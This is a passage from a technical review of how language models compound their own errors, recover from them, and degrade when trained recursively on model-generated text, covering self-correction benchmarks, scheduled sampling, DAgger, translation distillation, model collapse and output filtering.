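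Akarlar concludes that a model easily starts hallucinating and has difficulty stopping. But generating a new answer to these prompts gave a correct one only 10.4% of the time. If the model is usually wrong on a question, almost any disturbance will spoil a larger share of correct answers than it fixes of wrong ones. Akarlar reports control tests only for correcting answers, so the 87.5% rate for spoiling them has no proper comparison.

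The samples are also small. Three sweeps include the same correction at layer 20, with success rates of 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. This variation makes it hard to interpret another result, in which copying vectors at four consecutive steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%.

The experiment shows that this model can give both true and false answers to the same question, but not that a false sentence causes later false ones, because Akarlar changed the model's internal vectors and not the text.

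### Noticing and repairing errors

Snowballing does less harm if the model notices its mistake and corrects it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training, placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In one example, a model corrected the user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3 but did not correct the same claim in its own answer.

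The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer after 80% of the errors in the user's messages would do so after only about 28% of the errors in its own. Since the errors were identical in both cases, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui traces the problem to post-training. In ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

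Mistakes that models make on their own seem harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models caught false claims at much higher rates, but the researchers had picked out the false claim and asked about it directly.

Reasoning models are better at recovering from false claims. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their open models had solved. They cut off each model's written reasoning at a chosen point, inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and had the model continue from there eight times. Usually, most of the continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more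 often, and early errors did more harm.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning, which removed many such expressions, accuracy fell even though the content was the same. Models have also become better at locating mistakes. On a test of finding the first error in a worked calculation, GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 91% of the time.

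Recovery is less reliable when the mistake concerns the whole approach. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted reasoning that was wrong or addressed a different problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but performance reached at most about half its normal level.

Recognizing an error doesn't always undo its influence. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle before they solved it. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than without the draft.

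The advantage of reasoning models also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often.

A model's activations can also contain information about an error that its text never mentions. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to predict whether its reasoning was correct, with a score of 0.95 where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal in the activations to repair the reasoning. Chakrabarti's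 conclusion that snowballing is "invisible to the model itself" is based on measures of the model's outputs, which can miss information in its activations.

Most of these tests of recovery involve mathematics or logic, where a model can find a mistake by working through the problem again. But going over Goran's birthday again gives the model no new information about the date. Chakrabarti's results also don't show whether reasoning reduces the rise in false claims over the course of a biography, because all the models ran with reasoning turned off.

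## What happens when models train on their own output

A model that trains only on human text gets little practice in continuing from its own mistakes. Training on model-written text can supply that practice, but it can also teach a model to repeat the mistakes. Which of these happens depends largely on the target, meaning the text that training treats as the right continuation. Three procedures differ in where the target comes from:

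- Corrected continuation: the model's own tokens go into the context, but the target is what should come next.
- Unfiltered imitation: the target is text that a model wrote, whether or not it is true.
- Checked imitation: model-written text becomes a target, or earns a reward, only if it passes an outside check.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a gradual move away from teacher forcing. Their program goes through each training sentence one token at a time:

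1. The model predicts the next token from the context so far, and the program computes the loss for the true token.
2. The program flips a biased coin. With probability q it adds the true token to the context. Otherwise it adds a token chosen by the model.
3. The program moves to the next position, where the target is still the token from the original sentence.

At the start q is close to 1, because an untrained model's tokens would be useless as context. It falls as training goes on. In one of the paper's schedules, q after i batches of text is k/(k + e^(i/k)), where k is a chosen constant. With k = 1,000, q is 99.9% at the start, 50% after about 6,900 batches and 4% after 10,000.

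Bengio and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. On image captions, it raised a score from 28.8 to 30.6, and their entry came first in a 2015 captioning competition. The score measures overlap with human wording, not whether the captions are true. Replacing true tokens with random ones raised the score to 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from noise in general rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes. A network that always trained on its own tokens scored only 11.2.

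Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, pointed out a flaw in scheduled sampling. Suppose a model trains only on the eight dates from the toy corpus of birthdays, with the number and the month as separate tokens. Under teacher forcing, it learns that "January" always follows "9". Under scheduled sampling, the program may replace the "3" in a training example with a "9" that the model generated, but the target is still "May". The model therefore learns to give "9 May" some probability, although the date never occurs in the corpus.

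If q falls to 0, the number in the context has no connection with the target month. The best prediction after "9" is then how common each month is: 38% for "May" (three of the eight dates) and 25% for "January". If q stays at 50%, the best prediction is halfway between the two methods. "January" gets 62.5%, and the model writes a mismatched month after "9" in 37.5% of cases, however much data it has.

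The method is statistically inconsistent, because a model that matches the training distribution perfectly does not get the best score. Huszár concludes that the method pushes a network to predict each token from its position in the sentence and ignore the tokens before it. Such a network may recover from mistakes more easily, but only because its predictions depend less on what it has already written. Huszár suspects that the captioning results were good partly because training stopped before the network reached this point.

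### Asking an expert what comes next

Scheduled sampling goes wrong because its target stays the same even when the context contains a mistake. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning method, gets a new target for each situation. Ross and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as their bound on accumulated errors. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which the program acts, an expert states what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program retrains on these answers together with all the earlier data. In the version given by *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the expert also takes some of the actions during data collection.

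When an expert corrects a driving program that has steered to the edge of the road, the program learns to steer back, which helps keep errors from growing with the square of the sequence's length. Suppose a language model has written "Chen's birthday is 14" where the training text has "3 May". Scheduled sampling would train it to continue with "May", which makes the false date 14 May. An expert could supply "no, 3 May" instead.

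People can't annotate every partial sentence a language model might write, but for some tasks the correct next step is known in every situation. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a search system that retrieves several documents one at a time, and any wrong document stays in all later queries. The training data list the documents needed, so a program can compute the correct next step whatever the system has already retrieved.

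For general text, developers can use a stronger language model as the expert. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates an answer and a teacher model supplies next-token targets at each position. The student trains on its own text, but the teacher can't reliably supply facts it hasn't learned. If it hasn't learned Goran's birthday either, its guess becomes the target.

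In a related method, the student acts as its own teacher after receiving extra information, such as a worked solution. *CV-OPD* (2026) cites evidence that the solution can leak into the training signal and that the extra context can encourage rationalization. The student may then learn to write as if it had seen the answer, which it won't have when a user asks the question.

### Translations that become training data

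Machine translation researchers trained models on unfiltered model output well before chatbots became common. In knowledge distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's translations instead of human ones. In back-translation, a model creates extra training pairs by translating ordinary target-language sentences into the source language.

Raunak and colleagues estimated how many hallucinations these methods put into the new training data. They used their models trained with wrongly paired sentences, which they had added in four patterns of 21,000 pairs each. The table gives their estimates for about 160,000 sentences from distillation and one million from back-translation.

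| Wrong pairs in the first model's training data | Distillation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Not reported |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different unrelated translation | 119 | 5,009 |
| 21 translations, each attached to 1,000 different sources | 688 | 7,280 |
| 21 sources, each attached to 1,000 different translations | 124 | 3 |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 136 | 12 |

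The human translations contained an estimated 41 hallucinations. Distillation roughly tripled that number even without added errors, and multiplied it by 17 with the worst pattern of added errors. In that pattern, thousands of unrelated source sentences had the same few translations, so the model learned to produce those translations for new sources too. When the wrong pairs were exact repetitions, the model memorized 21 specific mistakes and seldom extended them to other sentences.

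The estimates are rough because a program counted a translation only if it was among the 1% least similar to their sources and either contained repeated phrases or appeared as the translation of several different sources. It could count at most 10,000 of the million back-translations, and it missed false translations that occurred only once and had no repeated phrases. The back-translation results also lack a comparison with a model trained on clean data. Raunak and colleagues did not train another model on the generated data, so they showed amplification over only one generation.

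### Model collapse

Concern about longer chains of models trained on one another's output grew as chatbots filled the web with text that future models might train on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare content in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

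They identify three sources of error, which can add up from one generation to the next:

- Statistical approximation error comes from training on a finite sample, which may leave out rare content. It disappears as the sample grows towards infinity.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the network can't represent the distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks.
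- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of loss, and would remain even with unlimited data and a network that could represent anything.

In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on this dataset and generated another, and so on for nine generations.

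When models trained on no original data after the first round, perplexity on real articles worsened by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later generations wrote more text that the first model considered highly probable, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

One experiment trained each generation of a language model on the previous generation's output. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued it with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Retraining made the text repetitive and irrelevant, but the model made false statements even before that, when it had been trained only on real articles. It described an "18th-century" church "which dates from the late 19th century".

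The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline. Beam search favours probable continuations, so it leaves out rare content even if the model has learned it. The researchers also tried penalising repetition, but this doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment.

### Why rare content disappears first

A small calculation shows how sampling alone can remove variety. A Gaussian (bell curve) is described by its mean and its variance, which measures its spread. We draw n = 100 numbers from a Gaussian and use the sample's mean and variance to define a new one. We then draw 100 numbers from that and repeat.

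The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean. As a result, the average squared distance from the sample mean underestimates the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/n, or 0.99. After 100 generations the expected variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the original. Most runs lose more than that. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average.

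Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at its starting value, but in the median run the variance still falls to about 36% of that value after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with this correction the variance shrinks to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be judged by single runs rather than by the average of many, since a developer trains only one series of models.

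Variance shrinks slowly when samples are large. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance takes a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value.

Rare facts are much more fragile. Suppose a fact makes up a share 1/n of what a model writes, and the next model trains on n sentences of its output. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

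This figure is almost the same for a thousand sentences as for a trillion. A larger sample would preserve that fact, but a larger corpus also contains more facts at risk of being lost, including the singletons that matter for birthdays. In the toy corpus, a sample of eight new sentences has a 34% chance of omitting Boris's birthday and a 10% chance of omitting Ana's, which appears twice.

If every model reproduces the frequencies in its training text exactly, the risk over several generations depends on how many copies the fact starts with:

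| Copies in the first corpus | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | Less than 0.00001% |

A fact that disappears from the text cannot come back unless a later model generates it by chance. If the process continues long enough, only one sentence remains, repeated throughout the text. Each sentence's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original text, so Ana's sentence in the toy corpus has a two in eight chance.

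Real networks don't exactly copy the frequencies in their training data. They may recover a lost sentence if it follows a pattern, but they can't recover a lost birthday, because no pattern predicts it. Greedy decoding and low temperatures can also speed up the loss of rare answers, because they favour common ones even before any sampling error occurs.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Both calculations assume that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. So does the theory in the *Nature* paper, as Shumailov and colleagues confirmed in an *Author Correction* (2025). But existing web data remain available after a developer releases a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared what happens when each model's output replaces the earlier data and when it is added to them.

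Researchers trained small transformers, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. When the new collection replaced the previous one as training data, the next model's loss on stories like the originals rose with each generation. When they added the new collection to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested whether later models preserved the distribution of those stories, not that of human writing.

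Keeping all the data also makes the training set bigger. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on equally large sets of entirely new synthetic text. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't fully explain why keeping the original data helped.

Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows the expected error compared with that of the first model:

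| Generation | Latest batch only | Synthetic data only, but more each time | All earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

When all data are kept, the ith batch is only 1/i of the total, so its random noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

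Rare content may still disappear despite this result, because one missing birthday hardly changes the average loss. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, keeping all the data greatly slowed the decline, but the generated faces still lost details such as glasses and accessories. Boris's sentence stays in an accumulating corpus, but it makes up a smaller share each time, and a model with limited capacity may not retain it.

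Research in 2026 has clarified which conditions matter but hasn't settled the question. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for Gaussians, that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention and that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. A constant share works better even if the total amount of real data is the same. The apparent contradiction with Gerstgrasser and colleagues arises because their training set keeps growing, so each new batch has less influence. When the training set has a fixed size, each round adds the same amount of sampling noise, and a shrinking share of real data corrects less and less of it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites another new paper on Gaussians, titled "Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes".

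Whether a model collapses also depends on where its synthetic text comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. In its mathematical setting, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if everything it learns from traces back to stable sources, but it collapses if it receives text, even indirectly, from models that have no such source.

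*SIGMA* (2026) tested a milder form of recursive training in which every generation started from the same base language model, so only the data could deteriorate. The variety of the output still shrank slowly and steadily over 50 generations. Each training set contained only 1,000 short passages, so the speed of the decline doesn't apply to a web-sized corpus.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers also disagree because they define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three define collapse by how the average loss on real data rises: catastrophically, at all, or without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare content disappears, or the models produce "hallucinated data" that the original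 distribution doesn't support. The last defines collapse as extra training data helping less than they used to.

Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. One group found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity also levelled off in an early version of the OPT-125m experiment. They think this result counts as collapse only because later models wrote text that the first model would never have written.

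Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average loss, because developers keep old data, filter new data and train on more of both. They expect some rare content to disappear but can't say how much. They note that in the simplest sampling process, the expected time to total collapse, when only one outcome remains, grows in proportion to sample size, so humanity could train trillions of models before noticing it. Even so, a fact with a single copy has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

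According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in some settings as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is a form of collapse, but it doesn't imply that the model gets worse than it was.

The forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues covers average loss, rare content and the value of extra data, but not hallucinated data. They also note that nobody had yet examined how replacing or keeping data relates to the definitions of model collapse that don't involve average loss. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence on language models as fragmented and are building a common set of tests.

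### False text or only less varied text

When a model loses rare facts, its answers to questions become less accurate, even if the text it writes unprompted stays accurate. If the toy corpus shrinks to "Ana's birthday is 3 May", everything in it is still true. But when someone asks for Boris's birthday, a model that has lost it is in the same position as with Goran's, and will probably give the most common date unless it declines to answer.

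Training on model output can also introduce errors directly. In the Gaussian example with the corrected variance, the mean drifts at random while the spread shrinks. After 100 generations of 100 numbers each, the mean has typically moved by about one original standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The numbers are then close together but centered on the wrong value, somewhat like a model that gives the same false answer every time. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* finds that drift in the mean and loss of variance contribute equally to the total loss of information.

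Keeping old data doesn't remove false statements either. Suppose a model repeats false statements as often as they occur in its training text, and also turns 5% of the true ones into false ones. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, 60% of the text is true after ten rounds. If developers keep all earlier text and add an equal-sized batch of model output each round, 90% of the accumulated text is true after ten rounds and 81% after 100. If half of every training set is new human text without errors, the true share settles at about 95%. A false date that models keep repeating doesn't cancel out the way random errors partly do in the regression analysis.

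Few experiments have measured factual accuracy over many generations. Keisha, Wu and colleagues did so in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), using Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They repeatedly fine-tuned it on Wikipedia passages, with its own continuations making up 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages. Between rounds, they tested it on 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions.

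One study describes three stages of decline in a model trained repeatedly on its own output. At first the model answers reliably. Then it gives wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence, and finally its answers turn into gibberish. More synthetic text made the decline faster. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the model moved to confident errors only in later generations, while with 100% it soon produced repetitive fragments. In one example with 25% synthetic text, the model gave the right answer with a probability of 0.999 before training, and a wrong one with a probability of 0.936 by the sixth generation.

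This is the most direct, though limited, evidence that a model can become less accurate before it becomes incoherent. The experiment had no control trained only on human text, so fine-tuning a chatbot on encyclopedia fragments could have caused some of the decline, although that wouldn't explain why accuracy fell faster with more synthetic text. The example question also came with a passage to read, so the model may have answered wrongly without having forgotten a fact. And in the published results for 100% synthetic text, the model answers that question wrongly before any fine-tuning, when it should be the same model that answered correctly in the other two conditions.

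The choice of training text strongly affected how quickly accuracy fell. When Keisha and colleagues trained the model on passages about religion, its accuracy on world religions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points after training on general passages. Over 15 generations, that is a loss of about 1 point instead of 13. Training on one subject may help a specialized model, but it requires knowing in advance which subject to protect.

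### Keeping only what passes a check

An outside check brings in information that the model's own text doesn't contain. How good the check has to be depends on how much more often it accepts true statements than false ones. In the example above, where a model turns 5% of true statements into false ones each round, let a checker screen the output before the next model trains on it, and add no human text at all:

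| How much more often the checker accepts a true statement than a false one | False share of the training text in the long run |
|---|---|
| 9 times (for example, 90% against 10%) | 0.7% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 1.2 times | 26% |
| Less than about 1.05 times | Rises towards 100% |

Even a mediocre checker can stop false statements from accumulating if it is better than chance at catching every kind of error. But if it accepts popular misconceptions as readily as facts, those misconceptions accumulate as if there were no check, even when the checker's average accuracy is high.

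Which errors get through depends on what the check examines. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Tests of a program miss faults that appear only on untested inputs. A check of only the final answer accepts lucky guesses and any faulty reasoning that led to them. If a model reliably answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, it will get about another 10% right by chance, so about one in seven accepted answers will be a guess.

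Human raters and reward models, which predict human ratings, also introduce their own preferences when they select output for training. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes research showing that repeated retraining on output selected by a reward model is a hidden form of preference optimization, which shifts the text towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer fluent, confident answers, such answers become more common whether or not they are true.

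Checking also doesn't restore missing content. Even if a perfect checker kept every sentence true, 84% of the facts that began with one copy could disappear within ten generations without new human text. An imperfect checker might make facts disappear faster. For example, if it compares claims with Wikipedia, it may reject a correct birthday because no article mentions the person.

Some methods don't use an outside check. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* has a model filter its output by its own confidence, and proves that under certain conditions this prevents collapse even when all the training data are synthetic. The filter should remove low-confidence guesses, such as a birthday to which the model gives a probability of 1/365. But it can't remove false statements that the model makes with high confidence, and it may discard true but unfamiliar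 ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models often fail to correct themselves even when told where the error is, and that flawed reflection can reinforce a false belief.
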